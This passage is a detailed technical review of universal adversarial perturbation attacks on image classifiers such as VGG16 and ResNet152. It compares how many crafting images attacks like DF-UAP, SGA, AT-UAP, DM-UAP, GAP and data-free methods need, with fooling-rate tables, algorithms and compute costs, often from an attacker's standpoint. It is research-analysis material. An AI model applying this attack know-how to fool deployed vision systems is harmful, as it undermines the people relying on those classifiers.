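Each update takes a random batch of 32 images, averages their gradients, changes v with the Adam optimiser and rescales v to the bound of 10. The main paper uses 1,000 updates because more helped very little. This takes 32,000 gradient passes, fewer than the 50,000 in Shafahi and colleagues' test. Zhang, Benz and colleagues give no running time. In the 2025 timings by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 200,000 passes of a plain attack on VGG16 took 28 minutes, so this attack would take about five minutes at the same speed.

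### From ten images to the whole collection

The supplement also reports tests of how many images the attack needs on VGG16. They compare ImageNet photographs with proxy images from Places365, a large collection of scenes. The targeted rate is the share of test images that VGG16 assigns to the target class.

| Crafting images | ImageNet, fooling rate | ImageNet, targeted rate | Places365, fooling rate | Places365, targeted rate |
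|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.1% | 66.0% | 41.9% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 92.3% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 53.1% |
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 81.6% | 92.8% | 81.7% |
| 5,000 | 93.2% | 80.8% | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| 10,000 | 93.6% | 82.3% | 92.8% | 81.6% |
| All | 93.6% | 82.6% | 93.2% | 83.5% |

With 1,000 or more images, neither the number of images nor the kind of photograph makes a clear difference. The remaining gaps are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

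Below 1,000 images, the kind of photograph matters a great deal, which doesn't fit the view that images are only noise. Ten ImageNet pictures were enough to push two-thirds of the test images into the target class, while ten photographs of scenes pushed almost none. An unlucky draw of ten scenes could explain part of this, but the gap is still 26 percentage points at 100 images.

The margin of 10 may be responsible. A network trained on ImageNet presumably gives its own training images clear, high scores, so the pattern has to become strong to beat them by that much. If scenes produce lower scores, a weaker pattern reaches the margin and the updates stop. A larger sample of scenes would include some whose scores are harder to beat. The published results don't test this guess.

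### Why a chosen label needs more images

With ten ImageNet pictures, the attack reached 93% of the fooling rate it had with 10,000, but only 80% of the targeted rate. With ten scenes, those figures were 45% and less than 1%.

Suppose the target label is "sea lion", and a photograph of a cat scores 15 for "tabby", 7 for "fox" and 1 for "sea lion". A good pattern lowers "tabby" by 10 and raises "sea lion" by 9. The scores become 5, 7 and 10, so the network outputs "sea lion". A less developed pattern also lowers "tabby" by 10 but raises "sea lion" by only 4. The scores become 5, 7 and 5, so the network outputs "fox", which is wrong but not the target. A pattern changes the label if any of the 999 other classes scores highest, but to force a label it must make one particular class outscore all the others on unseen pictures. A handful of crafting images contains few of the features that class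 will have to outweigh.

The target "fig" on VGG19 is an extreme case. Using all of Places365 instead of ImageNet images raised the fooling rate slightly, from 93.4% to 94.3%, but lowered the targeted rate from 74.4% to 24.3%.

However, the table for VGG16 scores the same targeted perturbations in two ways, so it doesn't compare a targeted attack with an untargeted one. Zhang, Benz and colleagues also built an untargeted version. With ImageNet images, it fooled VGG16 on 94.3% of pictures and ResNet152 on 90.1%, while the targeted version averaged 92.5% and 80.8% over eight target classes. They don't report how the untargeted version does with ten images.

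### How far to trust the ten-image result

Ten images can cover at most ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the 87.1% is strong evidence that an attacker doesn't always need pictures from most classes. The 87.1% is also higher than the 65.5% and 75.7% that plain gradient ascent reached on VGG19 with 500 images. Part of that gap probably comes from the number of updates, which was 1,000 for DF-UAP and 80 in the test that gave 65.5%. The refined gradient attack that *Enhancing Generalization* proposes fools VGG16 on about 90% of pictures, but it uses 500 crafting images.

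But the result comes from a single row of a table in a supplement. It covers one network, with no measure of how much the result depends on the choice of ten images. VGG networks also seem easier to attack with small samples, judging by how much worse gradient ascent did on ResNet152. The supplement doesn't name the target class, but it was apparently "sea lion", because the rates with 10,000 ImageNet images match those listed for that class elsewhere in the supplement. "Sea lion" is one of the easier targets on VGG16, with a targeted rate of 82.3%, compared with 63.6% for "combination lock".

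It is also unclear how the attack fills a batch of 32 from ten images. If it repeats them, it uses each image about 3,200 times, for a total of 32,000 gradient passes. If it uses each image once per batch, the run takes 10,000 passes. The researchers don't say whether they altered the images at random, for instance by cropping them, which would give the attack many variants of each. *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020) got much higher fooling rates with altered copies than without, using 0.1% of a collection of 93,945 texture photographs, or about 94 images.

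No one seems to have published a repeat of the ten-image test. The closest is by Weng and colleagues, who used the same update scheme with other loss functions on ResNet-50. Reducing the set to 100 ImageNet images had little effect on either the untargeted attack or a targeted one aimed at "grey owl". This makes the 100-image row more believable for a second architecture, but it isn't evidence about the ten-image result.

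### Whole collections of the wrong kind

With full collections, the case for proxy images is much stronger. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tried Places365 and two collections of everyday photographs, Microsoft COCO and Pascal VOC, on five networks. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*, list the targeted rates, averaged over eight target classes:

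| Crafting images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

The largest gap is 7.1 points, for Places365 on VGG19, and most of it comes from the failure on "fig". Fooling rates differ by less than three points in every case. The original 2017 attack depends much more on the kind of image. According to the supplement, it fooled GoogLeNet on only 28.2% of pictures using a proxy collection, compared with 78.9% using ImageNet. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) also found that the attack kept improving on three networks as the sample grew from 500 to 10,000 images.

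The crafting images have to be photographs, or at least something with similar structure. Zhang, Benz and colleagues also built sea lion patterns for VGG19 on plain white images and on random noise. The white images gave a fooling rate of 37.0% and a targeted rate of 0.1%, and the noise gave 33.5% and zero. Places365 photographs gave 92.8% and 74.9%.

The patterns made from white images and from random noise fail in different ways. VGG19 labels the white-image pattern "sea lion" when the pattern is shown alone, but the pattern loses its effect when it is added to a photograph. The random-noise pattern looks striped, and VGG19 labels it "zebra". So the claim that images behave like noise is only loosely true. The attack needs backgrounds with features that compete with the target, and random noise has none. Ten scenes on VGG16 did hardly better than white images did on VGG19.

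Zhang, Benz and colleagues must have counted changed labels in these rates, as other papers do, although they define the fooling ratio as the share of misclassified images. That share would include mistakes the network already makes on clean pictures. GoogLeNet gets about 30% of clean pictures wrong, yet they list a fooling ratio of only 24.8% for it with the random-noise pattern.

For untargeted attacks, they say the crafting images must come from the original training set, because the loss uses each image's true label. Weng and colleagues avoided the need for true labels by using the network's own predictions instead. They compared crafting with 20,000 ImageNet images and with 20,000 COCO images on VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet-50. For five of their six untargeted losses, switching to COCO lowered the average fooling rate by at most 2.5 points. For the sixth, the untargeted version of DF-UAP's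 margin loss, the rate fell from 88.3% to 77.5%. The targeted version reached about 78% with either collection.

Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the training data barely matters is too strong for the untargeted margin loss, but an attacker can choose another loss. The best one in this test lowers the similarity between the scores for the clean and the perturbed image and needs no labels. It fooled the networks on 96.1% of pictures when the training data was ImageNet and 95.6% when it was COCO. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) introduced this loss in *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack*, where they also tried to reduce the number of images and to replace photographs with artificial ones.

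### Other attacks with a few images

Some attacks do badly with very few images. Zhao, Ram and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Generate Image Source-Agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, ran a plain gradient attack on CIFAR-10 a thousand times, with four images each time. The perturbations always fooled the network on all four images, but they fooled it on fewer than 30% of unseen images from the same classes.

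This isn't quite evidence against the ten-image result. Their loss drops to zero as soon as an image gets a wrong label, and a second term penalises large perturbations. The optimisation therefore doesn't push the perturbation to be any stronger than those four images require, whereas DF-UAP keeps pushing until the target leads by 10. Zhao and colleagues address this by training an update rule on many small sets of images, so that it produces perturbations that also work on unseen images. They report a success rate 50% higher than the plain attack's, but the attacker needs all those other images beforehand.

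Training a second network to generate the perturbation can also fail with few images. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), a generator trained on 50 CIFAR-10 images, five per class, fooled a ResNet-101 on only 17.1% of validation images. But Weng and colleagues' generator still worked well with 100 ImageNet images, so the poor result may be due to the particular generator used in 2017 or its training.

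Recent papers add little evidence about ten images. *New Insight of Variance reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding* (2026) computes perturbations that change only a few pixels from ten CIFAR-10 images of a single class, such as ships or dogs. It tests them on those same ten images, so it doesn't show whether they work on others. In *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, Yan and Tian (2025) still write that most universal attacks need huge numbers of samples, and they list DF-UAP among the attacks that depend on data.

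Proxy images have had more influence. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) assumes the attacker has a public collection of images relevant to the task, which may differ from the target's training data in both content and labels. The attacker must also know the target's complete list of labels.

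## Six attacks compared at 500 and 10,000 images

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran six attacks with 10,000 ImageNet photographs and again with 500. Their comparison is better evidence of how much a small sample usually weakens an attack than a result from ten images on one network. Three of the attacks are the 2017 algorithm, mini-batch gradient ascent, and GAP, which trains a second network to generate the perturbation. The other three, SGA, AT-UAP and DM-UAP, are refinements of gradient ascent, and DM-UAP is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

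On ResNet152, the smaller sample ruined plain gradient ascent and did little harm to DM-UAP:

| Attack | 10,000 images | 500 images | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch gradient ascent | 90.3% | 18.9% | 71.4 |
| SGA | 92.9% | 43.0% | 49.9 |
| DM-UAP | 92.9% | 83.9% | 9.0 |

SGA and DM-UAP tie with 10,000 images, but with 500, DM-UAP fools the network on nearly twice as many pictures as SGA and more than four times as many as plain gradient ascent. The newer attacks therefore differ mainly in how many images they need to work well.

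### GAP: training a network to draw the pattern

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, do not adjust the perturbation's pixels directly. They train a generator, a neural network that turns one picture-sized pattern into another:

1. Draw one random pattern and keep it for the whole run.
2. Feed it to the generator and scale the output down if it exceeds the perturbation bound.
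3. Add the result to a batch of images and compute the target network's loss.
4. Change the generator's weights to raise that loss, then go on to the next batch.

The generator's input never changes, so its final output is a single perturbation, and the attacker can then discard the generator. The generator runs only once per batch, so it adds little computing.

The attack maximises the logarithm of the cross-entropy loss, H. The gradient of ln H is the gradient of H divided by H, so an image with a loss of 9 has a ninth of the influence it would have under plain cross-entropy, and one with a loss of 0.1 has ten times as much. This keeps a few badly misclassified images from dominating the gradient. Shafahi and colleagues cap their loss for the same reason.

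At a bound of 10, GAP fooled VGG16 on 83.7% of the validation set and VGG19 on 80.1%, a few points more than the 2017 attack. With a 2-norm of 2,000, it fooled VGG16 on 93.9% but ResNet152 on only 79.5%, compared with 88.5% for the 2017 attack on ResNet152.

### SGA: adding up gradients before taking the sign

Mini-batch gradient ascent uses only the sign of each batch's gradient, and *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* shows with a small example how this can go wrong. Two successive batches give these gradients for four entries of the perturbation:

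| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, first batch | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Gradient, second batch | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Sum of the two signs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sign of the summed gradients | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Entries 1 and 4 have the largest gradients, but after two updates they are back where they started because a tiny gradient in one batch cancels a large one in the other. Adding the gradients before taking the sign moves all four entries in the right direction.

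Larger batches also reduce this cancellation. In tests on VGG16, increasing the batch size raised the fooling rate up to a point, but very large batches lowered it. The paper's explanation, taken from research on training networks, is that noise in the gradients helps the optimisation escape narrow peaks of the loss that exist only for the crafting images. Very large batches leave almost no noise, so the optimisation tends to settle on such a peak.

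SGA, short for stochastic gradient aggregation, tries to combine noisy small batches with a steady overall direction. On VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet152 it works like this:

1. Take 250 images and make a scratch copy of the current perturbation v.
2. Pick 10 of the 250 at random and compute their average gradient at the scratch copy. Add this gradient to a running total, and move the scratch copy one step along its sign.
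3. Repeat step 2 until there have been 100 small batches, so that each image has been used four times on average.
4. Discard the scratch copy and move v one step along the sign of the total.

For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the small batches contain one and two images, and each image is used about twice.

SGA computes four times as many gradients as plain ascent, so it might do better for that reason alone. The researchers tested this by keeping the scratch copy at the end of each round instead of using the total, which took the same number of gradient passes and gave clearly lower fooling rates. But keeping the scratch copy amounts to plain ascent with batches of ten, where cancellation is at its worst. A fairer test would run plain ascent on batches of 250 for four times as many epochs.

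### AT-UAP: making the images harder to fool

Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*, change the crafting images instead. Before each update, they run a per-image attack in reverse, taking ten small steps that lower the loss for the image's true label and so raise the network's confidence in that label. They then compute the gradient for v on these altered images.

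Suppose a photograph of a labrador scores 12 for "labrador" and 9 for "golden retriever". A weak pattern that shifts the difference by 4 changes the label. If the ten steps change the scores to 20 and 7, that pattern fails, and the attack needs one that shifts the difference by more than 13. Such a pattern should be more than strong enough to change the labels of ordinary photographs.

AT-UAP also has a term that rewards v for making different images look alike to the network. For each image in the batch, take the list of class scores after adding v and scale it to length 1. Put these lists side by side as the columns of a matrix A. The attack lowers

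log det(AᵀA)

along with its main loss. For two images whose score lists have a cosine of c, the determinant is 1 − c². The term is 0 when the lists are perpendicular, about −1.7 at a cosine of 0.9 and about −3.9 at 0.99, so lowering it pushes the scores of all perturbed images towards the same profile. This builds on the finding by Zhang, Benz and colleagues that a universal perturbation largely determines the scores by itself. On VGG16, the average correlation between the scores for the perturbed image and those for the perturbation alone rose from 0.74 with clean crafting images to 0.84 with the full method. On ResNet152 it rose only from 0.63 to 0.65.

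The published fooling rates, averaged over five runs, are 97.5% on VGG16 and 91.5% on ResNet152. The reversed attack accounts for only a small part of them, since the rates were still 94.5% and 90.5% when Li and colleagues replaced it with random noise of the same size. The one-point gain on ResNet152 is hardly larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.8.

Li and colleagues got these results with plenty of images, using 1,000 batches of 32 from the ImageNet training data, or up to 32,000 different photographs. Extra variety in the images should matter more to an attacker who has only 500.

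### DM-UAP: moving the weights too

Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier attacks build the perturbation against one fixed set of weights. DM-UAP varies the weights as well as the images. Before each update to the perturbation v, it takes ten steps on a copy of the weights and ten on the images to lower the loss. The update to v then raises the loss. DM-UAP limits both changes to keep the copy and the images close to the originals.

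In effect, DM-UAP looks for a pattern that still works after the network and images are adjusted to reduce its effect. Suppose pattern A gives a loss of 5 on the original network and images but only 1 after the adjustments, while pattern B gives 4 before and 3 after. Plain gradient ascent would select A because its original loss is higher, whereas DM-UAP would select B because its loss is higher after the adjustments.

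Changing the weights while computing the perturbation helps against the original, unchanged network, probably because it has much the same effect as changing the pictures. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, changing W by a small amount D adds Dx to the layer's output, and a slightly different photograph could have produced a similar shift. The remaining layers then receive inputs that the 500 original photographs would not have produced. The adjustments change as v changes, so each photograph yields a new variant every time the attack returns to it.

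This would also explain why DM-UAP's advantage on ResNet152 disappears with 10,000 images. By then the sample has enough variety of its own.

### What the fooling rates compare

*Enhancing Generalization* contains an earlier test of four of the six attacks at the same two sample sizes:

| Attack | VGG16, 10,000 images | VGG16, 500 images | ResNet152, 10,000 images | ResNet152, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
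| 2017 attack | 76.7% | 25.3% | 79.4% | 19.1% |
| GAP | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.8% | 47.6% |
| Mini-batch gradient ascent | 93.5% | 81.7% | 90.8% | 23.4% |
| SGA | 98.0% | 89.8% | 93.2% | 52.1% |

On ResNet152 with 10,000 images, the rates for gradient ascent and SGA are within half a point of those Zhang and colleagues found. With 500 images, they are five to nine points higher, so a rate from a small sample depends more on who runs the test. The two studies agree on the order of the attacks and the size of the problem.

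Plain gradient ascent lost 12 points on VGG16 and 67 on ResNet152 when the number of images fell from 10,000 to 500. An attacker who read only the VGG16 columns would conclude that 500 images are nearly as good as 10,000.

GAP did surprisingly well with 500 images. It fooled ResNet152 twice as often as gradient ascent did, even though it was the weakest of the four on that network with 10,000 images. Perhaps this is because its generator builds the pattern from filters that repeat across the whole picture, so it can't easily fit details of particular photographs.

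The 2017 attack looks worse in these tests than in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues list its published rates in one table and a weaker re-run in another, and *Enhancing Generalization* does the same. In the latter, the re-run with 10,000 images is 4.6 points below the published rate on ResNet152, 4.4 points below on GoogLeNet and 1.6 below on VGG16, and it matches on VGG19. The apparent gap of 6.8 points on AlexNet doesn't count, because the published 93.3% is for CaffeNet. (A similar slip affects GAP, whose published 82.7% appears under GoogLeNet but was measured on Inception-V3.)

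The re-run falls further short of the published results when the sample is small. With 500 crafting images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of pictures, while the re-run fooled it on 16.6%. Different network weights or an earlier stop could explain the gap. On ResNet152 with 10,000 images, SGA leads the re-run by 13.8 points but the published result by only 9.2, so a third of its lead over the re-run comes from the choice of baseline.

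Zhang and colleagues report that with 500 images DM-UAP improves on SGA by 12.108%. They computed a perturbation on each of five networks and tested it on all five, which gives five white-box results and 20 transfer results. The reported figure is the average gain over all 25, in percentage points.

The white-box gain on ResNet152 is 40.9 points, about 14% of the total gain across all 25 combinations. An attacker who has ResNet152's weights and 500 images therefore gains far more from DM-UAP than the average of 12 points, which is a poor guide to any single case.

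The timing table in the supplement to *Enhancing Generalization* can be misread in the same way. The success rates it lists for VGG16, 62.1% for gradient ascent and 68.2% for SGA, are averages over VGG16 and four networks the perturbation was not made for. On VGG16 itself, the rates are 93.5% and 98.0%.

### Running time, memory and gradient passes

Zhang and colleagues timed four of the attacks on VGG16 with 10,000 images. The pass counts below are estimates that assume AT-UAP and SGA kept their original inner settings and all four attacks ran for 20 epochs.

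| Attack | Passes per image in each epoch | Total passes | Time | Passes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch gradient ascent | 1 | 200,000 | 28 min | 120 |
| AT-UAP | 11 | 2.2 million | 73 min | 500 |
| SGA | 4 | 800,000 | 89 min | 150 |
| DM-UAP | 21 | 4.2 million | 141 min | 500 |

SGA took longer than AT-UAP even though it made little more than a third as many passes, probably because it uses small batches. A graphics processor processes ten images at a time less efficiently than 125, and SGA's steps have to run one after another. AT-UAP and DM-UAP make all their passes on full batches. Plain gradient ascent is slow per pass for another reason, probably the time it spends loading images.

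The supplement to *Enhancing Generalization* gives a second set of timings, also on VGG16 with 10,000 images. Gradient ascent took 25 minutes and SGA took 73, a ratio of 2.9. The ratio in Zhang and colleagues' test was 3.2. Both ratios are below the fourfold difference in passes.

DM-UAP needs about 20 gigabytes of memory, hardly more than plain gradient ascent, because its inner steps run in sequence and can reuse the same memory. The 138 million weights in its copy of VGG16 take up about 0.55 gigabytes at four bytes each, and their gradients take up the same amount. An attacker whose GPU has less memory can reduce the batch size. Li and colleagues ran AT-UAP with batches of 32 on a single 12-gigabyte NVIDIA TITAN Xp.

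The running times are for 10,000 images, but DM-UAP is most useful with 500. At 20 epochs, a run with 500 images makes a twentieth as many passes, so it should take about 141 / 20 ≈ 7 minutes on VGG16. This estimate leaves out the time for fixed steps such as loading the network.

Such a run makes 210,000 gradient passes, nearly the same number as plain gradient ascent makes with 10,000 images. On ResNet152, it reaches 83.9% with only 500 images, about six points below the 90.3% that plain gradient ascent reaches with 10,000. With all 10,000 images, DM-UAP makes more than five times as many passes as SGA for the same white-box rate on ResNet152, and the extra computing helps only if the attacker wants the perturbation to transfer to other models.

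### Too few images or too few updates

The 500-image runs had fewer images but also fewer updates, 80 instead of 1,600, and either could explain their low fooling rates. The published rates for plain gradient ascent on ResNet152 fill only two of the four cells needed to separate the two causes:

| | 80 updates | 1,600 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 500 images | 20 epochs: 18.9% | 400 epochs: no result |
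| 10,000 images | 1 epoch: no result | 20 epochs: 90.3% |

The comparison lacks a run of 400 epochs on 500 images, which would take 200,000 passes, the same as the run that reached 90.3%. A rate close to 90% would mean that the original run stopped too early, and a rate near 19% would mean that the sample was too small. One epoch on 10,000 images would take 10,000 passes.

Stopping early seems to be at most part of the explanation. Under the usual settings, each update changes a pixel value by 1 out of 255, so ten updates can take it from zero to the bound of 10, and 80 leave plenty of room to change direction. DM-UAP reached 83.9% with the same number of images and epochs. So 500 images are enough for a strong perturbation against ResNet152, and a short run can find it if each update points in a good direction.

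The earlier test in *Enhancing Generalization* supports the same conclusion. It used batches of 250, so gradient ascent and SGA each made 40 updates from 500 images. On ResNet152, gradient ascent reached a fooling rate of 23.4% and SGA reached 52.1%. Since the images and the number of updates were the same, the difference must come from how SGA computes each update, including its three extra passes per image.

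Gradient ascent also had a lower rate on both ResNet152 and VGG19 with 80 updates in the 2025 study than with 40 in the earlier one. If a shortage of updates were the main problem, doubling them would probably have helped. This evidence is weak, though, because the two studies used different samples and smaller batches give noisier gradients.

The best evidence that the number of images itself matters comes from Shafahi and colleagues' experiment on Inception-V3, where a perturbation made from 500 images did much worse than one made from 5,000 after the same number of passes. However, the ten-image result on VGG16 came from 1,000 updates, so a long run on a very small sample can work when the target is easy to fool.

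An attacker can tell the two causes apart by measuring the fooling rate on both the crafting images and new ones. The rate should be low on both sets if the run stopped too early, but low only on the new images if the run used too few images.

*Semantic Router* (2025) reports both rates for attacks on models that take a picture and a question and answer in text. With ten crafting images, a perturbation confined to a frame around the picture worked almost perfectly on those ten but on only 10% of the test images for a model called Llava. With 50 crafting images, the test rate rose to 95%. More updates on the original ten would hardly have helped, since the attack had almost no room to improve on them. The test set had only 20 images, and steering a model's text answers is a different task from changing a label, so these results don't show how many photographs an attack on ResNet152 needs.

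More updates can also do harm if the perturbation starts to fit quirks of the sample. In *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this risk for a new attack that adds random noise during crafting. They prove an upper bound on its algorithmic stability, a measure of how much the result depends on the particular crafting images. The bound falls exponentially at first, then rises ever more slowly towards a fixed limit. If plain gradient ascent behaves similarly, 400 epochs on 500 images might overfit somewhat, but the damage would level off. However, the bound applies to their noisy attack, and a worst-case limit doesn't show the best stopping point for ResNet152.

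## Attacks that use no images

An attacker who has a network's weights can compute gradients without photographs by feeding the network either the perturbation alone or artificial pictures drawn by a short program. In 2017 an attack of this kind fooled VGG16 on 47% of ImageNet pictures. By 2025 the rate had reached 96%, about two percentage points below SGA's rate with 10,000 photographs.

### Overloading every layer

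*Fast Feature Fool*, published by Mopuri, Garg and Babu in 2017, gives the network only the perturbation v and changes v to make the hidden layers' activations as large as possible. A convolutional layer's activations are the outputs of its filters after a function called ReLU has replaced every negative value with zero. When the attacker later adds v to a photograph, the disturbance should grow from layer to layer, as in the singular-vector attack.

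Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, refined this into GD-UAP. Write lᵢ(v) for the activations of layer i when v is the only input. GD-UAP solves

maximise log( ‖l₁(v)‖₂ × ‖l₂(v)‖₂ × … × ‖l_K(v)‖₂ ) subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ 10

The K layers are the convolutional layers or, in GoogLeNet and ResNet152, mainly the last layer of each block. *Fast Feature Fool* uses each layer's mean activation instead of the 2-norm.

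Mopuri and colleagues found that multiplying the layers' activation norms gave stronger perturbations than adding them. Layers with large activations dominate the sum, whereas doubling any layer's norm doubles the product. For example, if pattern A produces norms of 200 and 1 in two layers and pattern B produces 100 and 4, A has the larger sum (201 to 104) but B has the larger product (400 to 200).

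The attack starts from random values and updates v with Adam. Most entries of v soon reach the bound of 10, and clipping then cancels further changes. *Fast Feature Fool* therefore halves v every 300 updates, which keeps the pattern but lets the entries change again. GD-UAP halves v only when the share of entries at the bound has almost stopped rising.

An input with values between −10 and 10 also differs greatly from a photograph, whose values run from 0 to 255. An optional version of GD-UAP therefore adds v to a background of random noise that has the training set's average brightness and a realistic range of values. The table compares both versions with random noise of the same size as v and with a version that uses training photographs as backgrounds.

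| Network | Random perturbation | *Fast Feature Fool* | GD-UAP, v alone | GD-UAP, noise backgrounds | GD-UAP, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 80.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 56.4% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 47.1% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 77.8% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 43.6% | 40.7% | 64.7% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | no result | 29.8% | 37.3% | 66.7% |

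Without backgrounds, GD-UAP did slightly worse than its predecessor on both VGG networks. Adding noise backgrounds raised its fooling rate by 18 percentage points on VGG-16 and 24 on VGG-19. Photographs raised it further. The objective doesn't use labels, so the photographs must have helped by providing information about what ordinary inputs look like.

On ResNet-152, the lack of photographs explains only part of GD-UAP's weak result. GD-UAP reached 37.3% without photographs and 66.7% with them, while the 2017 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 84.0%. Of the 47 points between 37.3% and 84.0%, about 29 come from the lack of photographs and about 17 from the rest of the method.

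A pattern that produces large activations on its own would not necessarily disturb photographs when added to them. In a linear network it would, because adding v would change a layer's output by exactly the output for v alone. Mopuri and colleagues found that in VGG-16 the size of the change was strongly correlated with the size of the output for v alone, though not equal to it, which is enough for the attack to work. They also measured how far each perturbation shifted the input to the last layer, relative to that input's original size. The shift was 0.87 for the perturbation made with v alone, 1.14 for the one made with noise backgrounds and 3.17 for the one made with photographs. The fooling rates followed the same order.

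The 2017 attack can't use noise this way. On GoogLeNet it failed to converge without images, and when crafted on noise it reached only 10.6%, almost the same as a random perturbation. It uses DeepFool to find the decision boundary near each input, and the boundary near noise apparently reveals little about the boundary near photographs.

*LymphNode* (2026), a method for controlling access to a neural network, still uses GD-UAP to disable the network for unauthorised users. Its designers chose GD-UAP because it needs no training data and they only have to disable one model, which they know.

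### Better artificial pictures

Later attacks replaced the noise with more useful pictures. In 2018 Mopuri, Uppala and Babu computed "class impressions", pictures optimised to get a high score for one class, and trained a generator on them. This takes a lot of computing because the attacker has to optimise many pictures before making the perturbation.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues found a much simpler alternative in their 2021 paper. Their attack minimises

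L = cos( k(x), k(x + v) )

where k(x) is the list of class scores for picture x. If the scores for two classes are (4, 1) before the attack and (1, 4) after it, the cosine is 0.47. Since this loss needs no labels, x doesn't have to show anything. They used artificial jigsaw images, patchworks with smooth pieces, and varied how finely each one was divided. The smooth pieces imitate the local smoothness of photographs, and the varying piece size imitates their mix of coarse and fine detail.

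They tested the same loss with several kinds of picture:

| Crafting pictures | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | ResNet152 | Average of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 40.3% | 72.3% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Flat images | 39.9% | 81.3% | 29.9% | 62.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.7% | 76.1% | 49.9% | 67.9% |
| Jigsaws, one frequency | 78.6% | 85.6% | 62.9% | 79.4% |
| Jigsaws, varying frequency | 87.6% | 89.5% | 65.4% | 84.1% |

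Replacing Gaussian noise with varied jigsaws added 39 points on GoogLeNet and 16 on average, so the kind of artificial picture matters a lot. Zhang, Benz and colleagues did not try to optimise the jigsaws further.

How well the perturbations worked also depended on image size. The one for VGG16 fooled the network on 89.5% of images at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, but only 54.1% at 168 by 168 and 64.8% at 280 by 280. Resizing v at random during crafting lowered the rate to 86.2% at 224 by 224, but raised it to 64.3% at 168 by 168 and 70.0% at 280 by 280.

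Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, returned to activations but changed which ones the attack uses. They split each layer's outputs before ReLU into a positive part, C₊, and a negative part, C₋. The attack maximises

Σ log ‖C₊(x + v)‖₂ − α Σ log ‖C₋(x + v)‖₂

ReLU turns an output of −0.1 into zero, so GD-UAP gets no gradient from it. TRM-UAP's negative term can push that output above zero, where the positive term then increases it. Adding the negative term raised fooling rates by roughly 8 to 18 points in tests with perturbations made on ResNet152 and GoogLeNet.

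Each sum covers only the earlier layers, which detect general features such as edges and textures. The cutoffs and α differ between networks. On VGG16, the attack drops the last 20% of layers from the positive sum and the last 30% from the negative sum. On ResNet152, it drops the last 70% and the last 80%, respectively.

*TRM-UAP* (2023) makes its artificial pictures more complex during the run. It raises the standard deviation of the noise, or the number of jigsaw pieces, at fixed intervals, according to the supplementary material. Liu and colleagues say that the optimisation has trouble converging if it starts with complex pictures.

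*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) borrows the jigsaws and the gradual increase in complexity to compute one fixed pattern that protects pictures from editing by diffusion models, a type of image generator.

### PSP-UAP: training samples from the perturbation

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, take their training samples from the unfinished perturbation. They noticed that a network classifies different parts of it as different objects. For example, DenseNet-121 labelled one whole perturbation "safe" but labelled crops of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot", among others. Unlike random noise, these crops contain features that the network associates with real objects.

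PSP-UAP works like this:

1. Start with a random v within the bound.
2. Generate an artificial picture, as in TRM-UAP, and add the current v to it.
3. Crop ten random regions from the sum and enlarge each to full size. These are the training samples.
4. Add v to each sample, then rotate the result by up to 6 degrees, rescale it by a factor between 0.8 and 4, or cut it into four blocks and shuffle them. The choice is random.
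5. Give each sample a weight, which is larger if v has little effect on it.
6. Compute the activations of the chosen layers and change v to increase them.
7. Clip v to the bound, and rescale it when too few additional entries are reaching the bound.
8. Test the fooling rate at regular intervals. Stop after a set number of tests without a new best rate, or after 10,000 updates.

In each sample, the background is an enlarged piece of the perturbation, and the whole perturbation is added on top as the attack.

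For the weight in step 5, let P be the network's class probabilities for the transformed sample without the added v, and Q the probabilities with it. The weight is

w = 1 / Σ P log(P/Q)

where the sum runs over all classes. It is the reciprocal of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose there are two classes and P is (0.9, 0.1). If v changes the probabilities to (0.1, 0.9), the divergence is 1.76 and the weight 0.57. If it changes them only to (0.8, 0.2), the divergence is 0.037 and the weight about 27. The sample that still resists the attack gets 48 times the weight.

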